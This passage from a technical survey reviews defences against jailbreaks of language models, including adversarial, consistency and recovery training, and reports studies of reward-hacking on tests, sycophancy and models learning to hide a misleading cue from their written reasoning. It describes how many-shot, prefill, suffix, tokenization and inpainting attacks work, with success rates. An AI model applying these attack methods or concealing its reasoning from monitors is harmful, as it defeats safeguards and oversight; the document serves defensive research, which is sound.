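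To find prompts that the training set lacks, they work backwards from the harmful reply. An ordinary language model predicts a reply from a prompt, and has no direct way to do the reverse. A diffusion language model learns to restore missing tokens anywhere in a text, so it can also fill in a missing prompt. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take a harmful request from HarmBench and a reply that complies with it.
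2. Hold the reply fixed and have LLaDA, a diffusion model with eight billion parameters, write 1,000 prompts that could have come before it.
3. Try each prompt on the model that is to be trained, score the answers with StrongREJECT's grader, and keep the 16 most effective prompts.
4. Train on those prompts with CAT.

This produced 1,600 prompts in all. Writing p(x | y⁻) for the diffusion model's distribution over prompts, the full objective is

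minimise E[ max over δ of ( log π(y⁻ | x + δ) − log π(ȳ | x + δ) ) ] + λ · KL(π₀ ‖ π), with x sampled from p(x | y⁻)

The retain set comes from UltraChat. Hu and colleagues removed CAT's limit on the length of δ, so only the number of search steps (20 for Llama, 40 for Qwen) constrains the attack. They made the same change to their CAT baseline.

### What the bound guarantees

Hu and colleagues prove that the risk under the diffusion model's prompts can't be too far from the population risk, provided the diffusion model is accurate. They measure accuracy by *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one set of prompts. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. If the loss always lies between −M and M, and the distance between the true distribution of prompts and the diffusion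 model's is at most ε on average over harmful replies, then

|population risk − diffusion risk| ≤ 2Mε

This ε is unrelated to the limit on δ. For any one harmful reply, changing the distribution of prompts can change the average loss by at most 2M times the distance between the distributions, and averaging over replies proves the result. With M = 3 and ε = 0.1, the two risks differ by at most 0.6.

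The guarantee is useful only if ε is small, and Hu and colleagues don't measure ε. It may well be large, because small differences add up over a long text. For example, the distance between a fair coin and one that lands heads 60% of the time is 0.1 for one toss, about 0.5 for fifty and about 0.85 for two hundred. At ε = 1 the bound is 2M, but any two numbers between −M and M differ by at most that much anyway.

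The training also departs from the theorem's conditions. Neither logarithm in the objective is bounded below, and Hu and colleagues removed the thresholds that CAT uses to limit them, so the training doesn't enforce any value of M. The theorem is about the average over everything the diffusion model might generate, but the training set contains only the most effective 1.6% of a finite sample.

A deeper limitation is that the population risk takes the worst case only over δ and averages over prompts. A model could therefore have a very low population risk and still fail on a rare phrasing, which an attacker can use every time. The bound is best understood as a reason to expect better coverage of ordinary language, where the past-tense failure occurs.

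### How well DAT worked

Hu and colleagues ran five attacks on 100 requests from JailbreakBench. One of them, *inpainting*, uses prompts that a diffusion model wrote to fit a harmful reply. The table shows the attack success rates for Llama-3-8B.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Plain request, resampled | Inpainting | Best-of-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% |
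| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| MixAT, with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% |
| Diffusion prompts without δ | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% |

DAT had a best-of-all attack success rate (ASR) of 36%, compared with 77% for MixAT and 88% for CAT. The difference was larger on Qwen2.5-14B, with 18% for DAT, 75% for MixAT and 93% for CAT.

Almost all of this advantage comes from inpainting. The best-of-all ASR for the other four attacks must be at least the highest of their separate rates and at most their sum, so it is between 13% and 17% for CAT, between 4% and 10% for MixAT, and between 8% and 18% for DAT. These ranges give no sign that DAT did better on those attacks. DAT also trains on prompts from the same kind of generator that the inpainting attack uses, which gives it an advantage over the other methods. The inpainting results still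 count against CAT and MixAT, because a real attacker could use a diffusion model too. But Hu and colleagues don't test the past tense or translation, their main examples of the gap.

The row without δ shows that varied prompts alone are not enough. That model resisted inpainting well but failed against Best-of-N on 88% of requests. DAT, which adds the continuous attack, reduced that failure rate to zero.

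Hu and colleagues also varied the number of diffusion prompts they trained on per request. Inpainting succeeded on 54% of requests when they used one prompt and on 22% when they used 16. The theory predicts this drop, but the main comparison gives 32% for a model trained on 16 prompts, so the exact figures depend on the run or its settings.

In another experiment, Hu and colleagues compared the 16 best of the 1,000 prompts with the 16 worst, adjusting the two models to be equally willing to answer harmless requests. Training on the best prompts gave 78% robustness to inpainting (an ASR of 22%), and training on the worst gave 39%. Even a single good prompt per request gave 46%. They conclude that the prompts must be likely ones, meaning that they naturally lead to the harmful reply. However, they ranked the prompts by their effect on the model they were about to train. Training on a prompt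 that the model already refuses changes the model little, however natural the prompt is. The experiment therefore shows that effective prompts make better training data, but it doesn't show whether their naturalness is the reason.

### Attacks longer than the training examples

A training set can also fall short in length. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, studied this for long fake dialogues. On Claude 2.0, five invented exchanges had no effect and 256 worked consistently. The average loss on a harmful reply, which falls as the reply becomes more likely, followed a power law in the number of exchanges n:

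loss = C · n^(−α) + K

When K = 0, this is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. C sets the line's height (its intercept), and α sets its slope, which measures how quickly the model picks up the pattern. If C is 8 and α is 0.5, the loss falls to 1 after 64 exchanges, when the harmful reply has a probability of about 37%. Doubling C raises the number of exchanges needed to 256, while halving α instead raises it to 4,096. If α were zero, adding exchanges would not strengthen the attack.

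Anil and colleagues fine-tuned a model on safe replies to fake dialogues of up to ten exchanges, then tested it on dialogues of up to 30. They also tried reinforcement learning on attacks of up to ten exchanges. Both methods raised the intercept of the attack's power law, which made the model safer against short attacks. They left the slope largely unchanged, so each further exchange helped the attacker about as much as before. Ordinary tasks that a model learns from examples in its prompt also followed power laws, so Anil and colleagues suspect that the attack exploits the same ability and would be hard to prevent without damaging that ability.

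Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, got a different result. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 examples, a mixture of ordinary conversations and fake dialogues that end in a safe reply. The slope became much flatter and in some tests disappeared. With 48 fake exchanges in the prompt, the share of acceptable replies on one set of harmful questions rose from about 55% to 98%. The model could still learn a harmless number task from examples, so the feared damage to that ability did not appear in this study.

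Ackerman and Panickssery attribute their model's generalisation to the variety of its training data. Half of their fake dialogues used the model's standard markers for who is speaking, and half used randomly invented ones. They found that without the invented markers, the model did not generalise beyond its training set. Dialogue length probably matters too. Their training dialogues contained up to 49 harmful exchanges, about as many as their longest tests, whereas Anil and colleagues trained on ten and tested on 30. Ackerman and Panickssery's result is good evidence that fine-tuning works at the lengths it covers. For longer dialogues they only extrapolated, and for one dataset the extrapolation suggested that the attack would start to work again at around 256 exchanges, which would need about 32,000 tokens, four times the context they used. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet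 4 largely withstood heavy attacks of this type, though OpenAI didn't report how long the dialogues were.

Suffixes appear to be easier. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, argue that a developer can train on short suffixes and still protect against much longer ones. Their theorem concerns much the same linear transformer that Fu and Wang later used for continuous attacks, again with N solved examples in its prompt. The attacker appends further examples and alters them, M_train of them in training and M_test in testing. Apart from terms that don't depend on these two numbers, the error is at most of the order of

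N² · M_test² / M_train⁴

If the attacker makes the suffix four times as long, M_test² grows by a factor of 16, and doubling the training length cancels this increase. The training length therefore needs to grow only with the square root of the attack length. If the training length stays fixed, the bound gets worse as the attack gets longer.

The theorem assumes that the suffix is not much longer than the prompt it follows. This excludes fake dialogues, where the invented exchanges may be hundreds of times longer than the real request, so the theorem does not contradict Anil and colleagues' findings. A fake dialogue also works differently from a suffix, since each exchange gives the model another example to copy.

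Fu and colleagues then trained five chat models with seven or eight billion parameters on GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, and attacked them with suffixes of up to 120 tokens. Training on 20-token suffixes cut the ASR by at least 30% in every case. Under GCG, the ASR rose with the ratio √M_test / M_train on all five models, with correlations above 0.7. The pattern was less consistent for four other suffix attacks, in some cases because training had already nearly eliminated their success. Training on shorter suffixes was also faster, taking about 14 hours for Vicuna-7B with 20 tokens and 20 hours with 50.

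Protection against other kinds of attack was uneven. Training Vicuna-7B on 20-token suffixes cut the success rate of DeepInception, which hides the request in layers of fiction, from 76% to zero, even though the training data contained no fiction. PAIR's success rate fell only from 84% to 42%. PAIR may have remained more effective because it revises its prompts based on the model's replies, while DeepInception uses a fixed template. Training on 50-token suffixes left PAIR at 55%, so longer suffixes did not make up for the lack of readable attacks in the training data.

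## Using the model's own answer to the plain request as the target

The developer needs a safe response to pair with each attack in the training set. The model can often supply it, because it already refuses the same request when someone asks plainly. A jailbreak can be seen as a failure of consistency, in which adding a story, a persona or a suffix changes the model's behaviour although the harmful request stays the same. *Consistency training* teaches the model to respond to the attacked request as it responds to the plain one.

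Chua and colleagues developed the basic method in 2024 to reduce sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with a user's mistaken opinion. A model that drops a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one has much the same fault as a model that gives in to a jailbreak. Irpan and colleagues applied the method to jailbreaks in October 2025 and tested it on four open Gemma models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

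### Building and filtering the pairs

Irpan and colleagues took harmful requests from HarmBench and wrote several attacked versions of each, using role-play, adding a prefix or suffix, or placing the request in a long list of harmless ones. The model answered the clean request and the attacked versions. The researchers kept a pair only if the model refused the clean request and complied with the attacked one, which left 830 to 1,330 pairs per model.

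The developer keeps a pair only if the model refuses the plain request and complies with the attacked version. If it complied with the plain request, training on the pair would teach it to comply under attack too, and if it already refused the attacked version, training on the pair would teach it very little. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 plain requests, and an attack then succeeds on 40 of those 90, so the developer keeps 40 pairs. The ten requests that the model answers even without an attack are excluded, so ordinary refusal training has to cover them.

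The filter leaves less data for safer models. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) started with 400 harmful prompts and four attacked versions of each. They kept a prompt if the model refused the clean version and complied with at least one attacked version. This left 175 prompts for Gemma-3-4B but only 65 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which already refused nearly everything.

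### Matching the output or the activations

Irpan and colleagues compare two ways of training on these pairs. The first is Chua's method, *bias-augmented consistency training* (BCT). The original model π₀ answers the clean request x once, and that answer becomes the target for the attacked request x̃:

BCT loss = −log π(ȳ | x̃), with ȳ sampled from π₀(· | x)

The method uses the ordinary SFT loss, and only the source of the response is new. Irpan and colleagues generate all the responses before training and go through the data once.

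The second method, *activation consistency training* (ACT), uses no response at all. It trains the model so that its activations on the attacked request resemble those of the original model on the clean one:

ACT loss = average over layers and token positions of ‖h(x̃) − h₀(x)‖²

Here h is the activation vector of the model being trained, and h₀ is that of the frozen original. If h₀ is (2, 1) at some layer and position and h is (1, 3), that position contributes 1 + 4 = 5 to the average.

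Irpan and colleagues first checked that matching activations could work in principle. They gave Gemma 2 2B questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and overwrote its activations with those from the same questions without the suggestion. The model then avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% without overwriting. Overwriting a single layer gave only 65%, so ACT matches activations at every layer.

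The two prompts differ in length, so it is unclear which positions to compare. Training on all positions was unstable, so ACT compares only the run of matching tokens at the end of both prompts. That run includes the request if the attack comes before it, but little more than the markers that close the user's turn if the attack comes after it. A prefill leaves nothing useful to match, because a model's activations on the prompt don't depend on text that comes later. Gautam and colleagues found that BCT was a viable way to train against prefills but activation matching was not.

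### Results on Gemini and Gemma

Irpan and colleagues also tried two alternatives. One was DPO on the attacked request, with the model's answer to the clean request as the preferred response and its answer to the attacked request as the rejected one. The other was SFT on responses from an older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning turned off. ClearHarm is a set of unambiguously harmful requests, to which the researchers added jailbreaks.

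| Training | ASR, ClearHarm | ASR, WildGuardTest attacks | Safe XSTest questions answered | Harmless attack-style prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| SFT, older model's responses | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| DPO | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |

Averaged over the two tests of each kind, BCT reduced the ASR to 5.7%, and the model still answered 75.5% of harmless prompts. With ACT, the ASR was 38.1%, and the model answered 88.3% of harmless prompts. Using both losses together gave 6.6% and 75.7%, about the same as BCT alone. Irpan and colleagues suspect that the BCT gradient overwhelmed the ACT gradient, since ACT works best with a very small weight.

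The drop from 98% to 73% in the last column suggests that the model partly learned to refuse prompts written in the style of a jailbreak, as Llama 2 did when trained only on WildJailbreak's harmful attacks. Irpan and colleagues left out harmless examples to compare the methods in isolation, and they expect that adding them would fix the problem, as it largely did for WildJailbreak. The helpfulness figures are rough because they come from 86 and 105 prompts, and the researchers agreed with the automatic judge on 79% of the 104 difficult cases they checked by hand.

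ACT was weak on Gemini but worked better on Gemma 2 27B, where it cut the ClearHarm ASR from 71% to 14% without making the model refuse more harmless prompts. On the newer Gemma 3 27B, it cut the ASR only from 76% to 56%. ACT also changed the style of the responses. When a test prompt told Gemini to play a boastful expert and explain how to make a drug ingredient, the model refused outright after BCT, but after ACT it stayed in character and only warned about the danger and the law. The ACT response is closer to the safe partial answers that some developers now prefer.

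Gautam and colleagues had less success with BCT. They trained five open models with it, and the average ClearHarm ASR went from 35% to 36%. On Gemma 3 27B, the ASR went from 49% to 51%, whereas Irpan and colleagues had measured a fall from 76% to 11%. Gautam and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, known as a low-rank adapter, and had only 164 prompts for that model. Neither seems enough to explain the failure. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) also trained adapters, on just 100 requests, and BCT cut the ASR on three models from 32–38% to 4% or less. They went through the data five to nine times, so the amount of training may matter more than the number of prompts.

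Gautam and colleagues had better results with a variant that matches the model's attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. This variant lowered the average ClearHarm ASR to 27%, but it raised the ASR of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had almost no failures to correct, from 6% to 27%.

### Fresh and stale responses

Irpan and colleagues give two reasons for using the model's own answers instead of a stored dataset. *Specification staleness* arises when the developer changes the rules. If a company moves from flat refusals to safe partial answers, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, training on old refusals would undo some of that change. *Capability staleness* arises when a weaker model wrote the responses and the new model learns to write like it. WildJailbreak, whose refusals come from GPT-3.5, could have both problems.

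BCT avoids specification staleness by design, provided the developer regenerates the responses whenever the specification changes. The evidence on capability staleness is mixed.

The strongest support for this method comes from experiments on sycophancy. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 90% to 66%. It scored 89% when trained on its own answers instead.

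Responses from older models worked fairly well as targets for jailbreak training. As the table shows, the model trained on Gemini 2.0 Flash's responses answered more harmless prompts than the BCT model, but more attacks succeeded against it. On Gemma 3 4B, training on Gemma 2's responses cut the ClearHarm ASR to 4%, while BCT cut it only to 34%. The models trained on older responses scored lower on MMLU, but only by 0.5 to 1.6 points. Irpan and colleagues suggest that a gap of one generation may be too small to do much harm. The content of the responses probably also matters, since a refusal contains little reasoning or knowledge that a weaker model could get wrong.

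Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, studied *adversarial tokenization*, an attack that leaves the text of a request unchanged but splits it into tokens abnormally, for example "w" and "ire" instead of "wire". A search for the most effective split succeeded on 40% of harmful requests against OLMo-2-7B, an open model. Training on abnormally split prompts, with the model's own answers as targets, cut the success rate to between 2% and 3%.

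Wolf and colleagues then replaced the targets for harmless prompts with answers from the older public dataset Alpaca and kept the model's own refusals for the harmful ones. The attack still succeeded only 2% of the time, but the model lost more accuracy on all three benchmarks. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, the loss was more than three times as large as with any of the consistency methods. This suggests that fresh responses matter most for ordinary prompts, which fits the weak effect of stale refusals in the Gemini experiments.

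### Training on the model's current replies

BCT takes its responses from the model as it was before training, so it is not on-policy. Han and colleagues argue that a model trained on a fixed set of responses tends to memorise their wording and the style of the attacks. Their alternative is *on-policy consistency training* (OPCT), in which a frozen copy of the original model acts as the teacher. Each step goes as follows:

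1. The student, which is the model in training, writes a reply y to the attacked request x̃.
2. The teacher reads the clean request x followed by the student's reply, and computes the probability it would have given each token.
3. Training adjusts the student to reduce the difference between the two models' log-probabilities.

For token t, the difference is

δₜ = log π(yₜ | x̃, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − log π₀(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

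Suppose the student gives the first word of a harmful reply a probability of 0.90 and the teacher gives it 0.01. Then δ is 4.5, and training makes that word less likely. If the student instead opens with a refusal, and the probability of that opening is 0.10 under the student and 0.99 under the teacher, then δ is −2.3 and training makes the opening more likely.

The sum of δ over a reply, averaged over the student's replies, equals KL(π(· | x̃) ‖ π₀(· | x)), the *reverse* KL. With enough sampled responses, BCT would minimise the same divergence with the two distributions swapped. The BCT runs in this experiment had one stored response per prompt, so they rewarded only the stored wording of a refusal, as SFT usually does. OPCT avoids this because if the student under attack already refuses with the same phrasings as the teacher, at the same frequencies, δ sums to zero for every reply, so there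 is nothing to correct.

Han and colleagues trained three models on 100 HarmBench requests paired with PAIR jailbreaks, and tested them on 100 others. They also used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each defended model on 15 requests. Each attacker was a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model that wrote a jailbreak, received the target's reply and its StrongREJECT score, and revised the attack up to four times. It was rewarded for the best score it reached. The researchers then gave each attacker eight sessions of five attempts on each of 83 new requests. A single success in those 40 attempts counted as a failure of the defence.

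The paper gives inconsistent figures for BCT's average ASR against this attacker. The abstract implies 13%, the introduction gives 87%, and the results section gives 5%. The table below uses the appendix's results for each model, which average 9.6%. The paper's chart shows the same pattern as the appendix, with more attacks succeeding after BCT than after OPCT on the two Qwen3 models. The last three columns are scores on hard science questions (GPQA), mathematics problems (MATH-500) and IFEval.

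| Model and training | ASR, fixed attacks | ASR, adaptive attacker | GPQA | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 31.6% | 95% | 40.9% | 89.2% | 84.3% |
| BCT | 0% | 16.9% | 39.4% | 87.6% | 45.3% |
| OPCT | 0% | 0% | 43.4% | 88.6% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 37.8% | 100% | 57.1% | 80.8% | 84.1% |
| BCT | 4.1% | 12.0% | 16.7% | 57.4% | 76.9% |
| OPCT | 0% | 1.2% | 37.9% | 59.2% | 76.2% |
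| gpt-oss-20b, original | 36.2% | 94% | 62.6% | 90.6% | 74.1% |
| BCT | 0% | 0% | 3.5% | 6.8% | 10.2% |
| OPCT | 1.1% | 0% | 57.6% | 88.4% | 62.1% |

The two methods differ little under the fixed attacks but clearly under the adaptive attacker on the smaller Qwen model. On gpt-oss-20b, BCT's perfect score is almost meaningless because the model had stopped being useful. It scored 3.5% on GPQA, where guessing among the four options would give 25%, so it must usually have failed to give an answer at all. Han and colleagues note that it refused far too much.

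It is less certain that stored responses caused this collapse. Han and colleagues trained the BCT models with a learning rate at least ten times OPCT's, and they describe a training set of only harmful requests. Akhondzadeh and colleagues had already seen a model refuse every safe question when they trained it without a term for harmless prompts. A BCT run with a lower learning rate and some ordinary conversation in the training data would be a fairer comparison. Qwen3-8B also lost 19 points on GPQA and 22 on MATH-500 after OPCT training, which is hard to reconcile with the "minimal capability degradation" in the paper's title.

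The adaptive attacker was limited too, because it learned from examples of PAIR jailbreaks, the same kind used to train the defences, and wrote no suffixes, ciphers or long fake dialogues. OPCT also takes longer, because the student has to write new replies throughout training. The three runs took about 16 hours in total, compared with about 20 minutes for BCT.

### When the plain answer is a bad target

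All these methods depend on the model behaving well when nobody is attacking it. If it answers a harmful request asked plainly, consistency training can make it answer the attacked version too. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge this, and their filter is the obvious remedy. It works for BCT, which trains on a single refusal that has passed the filter, but OPCT trains the student to match the teacher's whole distribution of replies. If the teacher complies with a plain request 5% of the time, a student that matches it perfectly will also comply 5% of the time under attack, which could matter if an attacker keeps trying.

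In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested consistency training on models that were already misaligned. They fine-tuned open models to misbehave in one of four ways, then applied seven kinds of consistency training, including BCT and ACT. The table gives the average change in how often the models misbehaved, in percentage points, over 20 runs each.

| Existing fault | ACT | BCT |
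|---|---|---|
| Cheating on tests to get a high score | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Broad misbehaviour learned from narrow bad advice | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Reliance on misleading clues in restaurant reviews | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Africa and Mani propose that consistency training suppresses faults that depend on the prompt's wording and strengthens those that appear under every wording. If a model flatters the user on 80% of clean prompts and 60% of altered ones, training it to respond to altered prompts as it does to clean ones raises the second figure to 80%. The increase in sycophancy under BCT is weak evidence, though, since sycophancy fell in seven of the 20 runs.

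As Africa and Mani point out, these results don't contradict the reductions in sycophancy that Irpan and colleagues found, because Irpan's models usually gave honest answers to clean prompts. In a separate comparison on Llama 3.1, consistency training raised sycophancy by about 20 points in models that had only been pretrained, but hardly changed it in the versions that Meta had already trained as assistants. Africa and Mani recommend correcting stable faults first and attacking the model again after consistency training.

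They also found that the average StrongREJECT score, which measures harmful compliance on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after consistency training. It rose in 489 of 494 runs. Consistency may not be the cause, since fine-tuning on answers that contain no refusals may well weaken refusal whatever the method. The jailbreak pairs that Irpan and colleagues use avoid this problem because every target is a refusal. It is a greater concern for developers who use consistency training only against sycophancy.

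Another objection is that the text around a request should sometimes change the answer. When a prompt for a short story hides a request for a poison recipe, BCT would train the model to give the same flat refusal as for the recipe alone, even though a harmless story would be more helpful. Irpan and colleagues also warn that a model might learn to ignore too much of its prompt, and say their tests for this were not exhaustive.

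In adversarial tokenization, the clean and attacked prompts contain exactly the same text. Wolf and colleagues prove that splitting the prompt into different tokens leaves the best achievable predictions unchanged, so the original answer is always the right target, but no such proof is possible for role-play. They suggest that this equivalence between prompts is why matching activations worked so well in their experiments. Matching them at the last token of the prompt was the only method that also reduced the success of a suffix attack on all three of their models, although it reduced accuracy the most on the two smaller ones. There is good reason to want the same activations when two prompts mean the same thing, but if one adds a fictional setting, the activations should presumably reflect it.

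Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, raise the further concern that BCT can hide a fault without removing it. When a model reasons in writing before it answers, BCT trains that reasoning to match what the model wrote for the clean prompt. The clean prompt contains no misleading cue, so the reasoning written for it never mentions one. The model may therefore learn to stop mentioning the cue while still following it, which would make the fault harder to detect from the reasoning.

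They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b, using multiple-choice questions with cues that pointed to a wrong answer. They looked only at questions where adding the cue had switched the model to that answer. After BCT, both models mentioned the cue much less often, including for kinds of cue that were not in the training data. A control version of BCT, trained without cues, barely changed this rate, so the consistency objective caused the drop.

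Their alternative, *rate matching*, constrains only how often a chosen behaviour occurs. The model answers each question many times with and without the cue. Let p be the share of answers that follow the cue when it is present, p₀ the share that give the same wrong answer when it is absent, and T either 1 or 0 for a single answer that does or doesn't follow the cue. The reward for an answer to the prompt with the cue is

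reward = −(p − p₀) · (T − p)

If p is 0.40 and p₀ is 0.05, an answer that follows the cue gets −0.21 and one that resists it gets +0.14. The reward shrinks to zero as the two rates converge, and it doesn't depend on the content of the reasoning. On kinds of cue left out of training, rate matching reduced Llama's switches to the wrong answer about as much as BCT did. It also reduced them on gpt-oss-20b, where BCT made no improvement on average. Rate matching did not make either model significantly less likely to mention those cues, but gpt-oss-20b mentioned the kind of cue used in training less often, so the method reduces the problem without eliminating it. It also needs far more sampling, with 128 answers to each version of every question.

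Imran and colleagues leave jailbreaks to future work, but the concern seems to apply there too, because models sometimes point out the trick in their replies, as the small GPT-5 models did when they refused requests framed as history. Training on the model's refusal of the clean request would teach it to omit that remark. With rate matching, T could be defined to record only whether the reply helps with the harmful request, so the model could still point out the trick or write the harmless part of the story.

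## Training a model to turn back after an unsafe start

Most of the targets that developers use in safety training are refusals from the first word. A model that learns them well may open safely under nearly every attack and still give a harmful answer once its first few words agree to help. Akhondzadeh and colleagues therefore separate two abilities. *Safe entry* means opening with a refusal when the request arrives inside an attack. *Recovery* means turning to a refusal after the reply has begun to comply. They define the *recovery probability* as

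r(x̃, w) = the probability that a model given the prompt x̃, with w as the opening of its reply, goes on to refuse

If w is empty, this is the ordinary refusal rate. Because a model writes one token at a time, the recovery probability at any point is an average over the next token v:

r(x̃, w) = Σ π(v | x̃, w) · r(x̃, w followed by v), summed over all tokens v

Suppose a model opens with a refusal 99% of the time and with compliance 1% of the time. Its overall refusal rate is 99% if it never recovers from a compliant opening and 100% if it always does, a difference that would be hard to detect in a test of a hundred requests. But if an attack makes the compliant opening 90% likely, a model that never recovers refuses 10% of the time, while one that always recovers still refuses every time.

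### Why safety training changes mainly the first few words

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) measured how far into a reply safety training changes a model's predictions. They had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo answer 330 harmful requests, then compared the chat and pretrained-only versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B on those answers. The per-token KL divergence between the two versions' predictions was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards, so a few words into a harmful answer, the chat model predicted the rest much as the pretrained model did. As the researchers prefilled more of the harmful answer, the chat models' attack success rate rose from near zero to over 50%.

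They also tried the reverse, giving the pretrained models the first words of a refusal. Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests on its own, to 16.4% when its reply had to begin "I cannot", and to 2.1% when it had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". The model had already learned from pretraining how refusals continue. Safety training can therefore reduce harmful answers just by raising the probability of a few opening words. It seems to have done so in Llama-2-7B-Chat, which began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the requests.

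Neither SFT nor RLHF discourages the shortcut. People writing demonstrations don't naturally write a refusal that starts halfway through a harmful answer. In RLHF, once nearly all of the model's replies open with a refusal, training rarely penalises what it would have written after a different opening. The shortcut is also easy to undo. Six steps of fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the ASR of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the largest changes were again in the first few tokens.

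In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) attribute the pattern to differences in the size of the training signal at each position. If the pretrained model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.05 and the tenth word 0.95, the slopes of their losses are 0.95 and 0.05, so the training signal is 19 times as large for the first word as for the tenth. They prove a general version for SFT and DPO. If the pretrained model predicts every token beyond some position with probability above 1 − ε, the gradient at those later positions is at most proportional to √ε, and with small enough training steps the model's predictions there stay close to the original ones.

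Their measurements support the idea better than they support the theorem. The probability of the next token rose sharply over the first few positions for both refusals and harmful answers, but they describe the later values as around 0.5. With ε at 0.5, the bound is too loose to rule anything out. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also traces shallow safety training to gradients that concentrate on early tokens.

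### Refusals that begin partway through a harmful reply

Qi and colleagues' remedy is to write the unnatural examples that people leave out. Each *recovery example* has a harmful request x, a harmful answer y⁻ and a refusal ȳ, and the model learns to refuse after the first k tokens of the harmful answer:

loss = −log π(ȳ | x, y⁻₁, …, y⁻ₖ)

Half the time k is zero, which gives an ordinary refusal example. Otherwise k is a random number from 1 to 100. The resulting text is incoherent, since an apology directly follows a first step of instructions. The loss counts only the refusal, so the model doesn't learn to write the harmful part. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 such triplets, along with harmless instructions answered by the original model.

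| Attack | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The last two rows are more interesting because the training data contained no suffixes or unusual sampling. Both attacks work by getting the model past its usual opening, and recovery training helps the model turn back after that. Scores on general benchmarks barely changed.

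These prefills were shorter than the longest ones used in training. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested much longer prefills, taken from harmful answers that averaged over 3,500 tokens. After 500 harmful tokens, the original Gemma-2-9B chat model refused at most 1.3% of requests on any of four datasets, while a version with recovery training refused between 47% and 61%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such training only moves the point of failure to longer prefills. Still, the improvement at 500 tokens is large. They counted a response as a refusal only if a stock refusal phrase appeared in the next 50 tokens, so a model that changed the subject would have counted as a failure.

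Claude Sonnet 4, which they describe as strongly trained in this respect, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 harmful tokens. When they inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn into the middle of the reply, refusals rose to over 95%, even after 500 harmful tokens. This method needs no training. The result suggests that the model could still recognise the harmful text but did not use that ability when continuing a reply as usual. However, a person running an open model could leave the marker out.

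Lyu and colleagues cut off a genuine refusal at a random point and added a short harmful passage for the model to continue. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat in three ways and tested the resulting models with harmful passages of 25 and 100 tokens, placed either after part of a refusal or at the start of the reply.

| Refusals in the training data | After a refusal, 25 | After a refusal, 100 | At the start, 25 | At the start, 100 |
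|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the first word | 76.6% | 85.8% | 75.3% | 84.3% |
| After a harmful opening | 18.4% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 20.9% |
| After the worst of 32 insertions | 2.7% | 5.9% | 6.5% | 21.2% |

The method in the last row applies the inner search of adversarial training to the reply. For each example, it tries 32 random positions for the harmful passage and trains on the one where the model is most likely to continue the harm rather than refuse again. Lyu and colleagues say that training on harmful openings transfers poorly to later insertions, but that training removed about three quarters of the successes at 25 tokens without using any later insertions. Both kinds of recovery training used harmful passages of exactly 50 tokens, which may be why both did worse at 100.

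### A chance to refuse at every token

*Decoupled refusal training* (DeRTa) goes further by training the model to turn back at every position in a harmful answer. Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* after measuring where in a response refusals occur. Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 480 of 800 jailbreak requests, and 478 of those refusals had a refusal word within the first five tokens.

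The DeRTa loss has two parts:

loss = −log π(ȳ | x, y⁻₁, …, y⁻ₖ) − Σₜ log π("sorry" | x, y⁻₁, …, y⁻ₜ₋₁)

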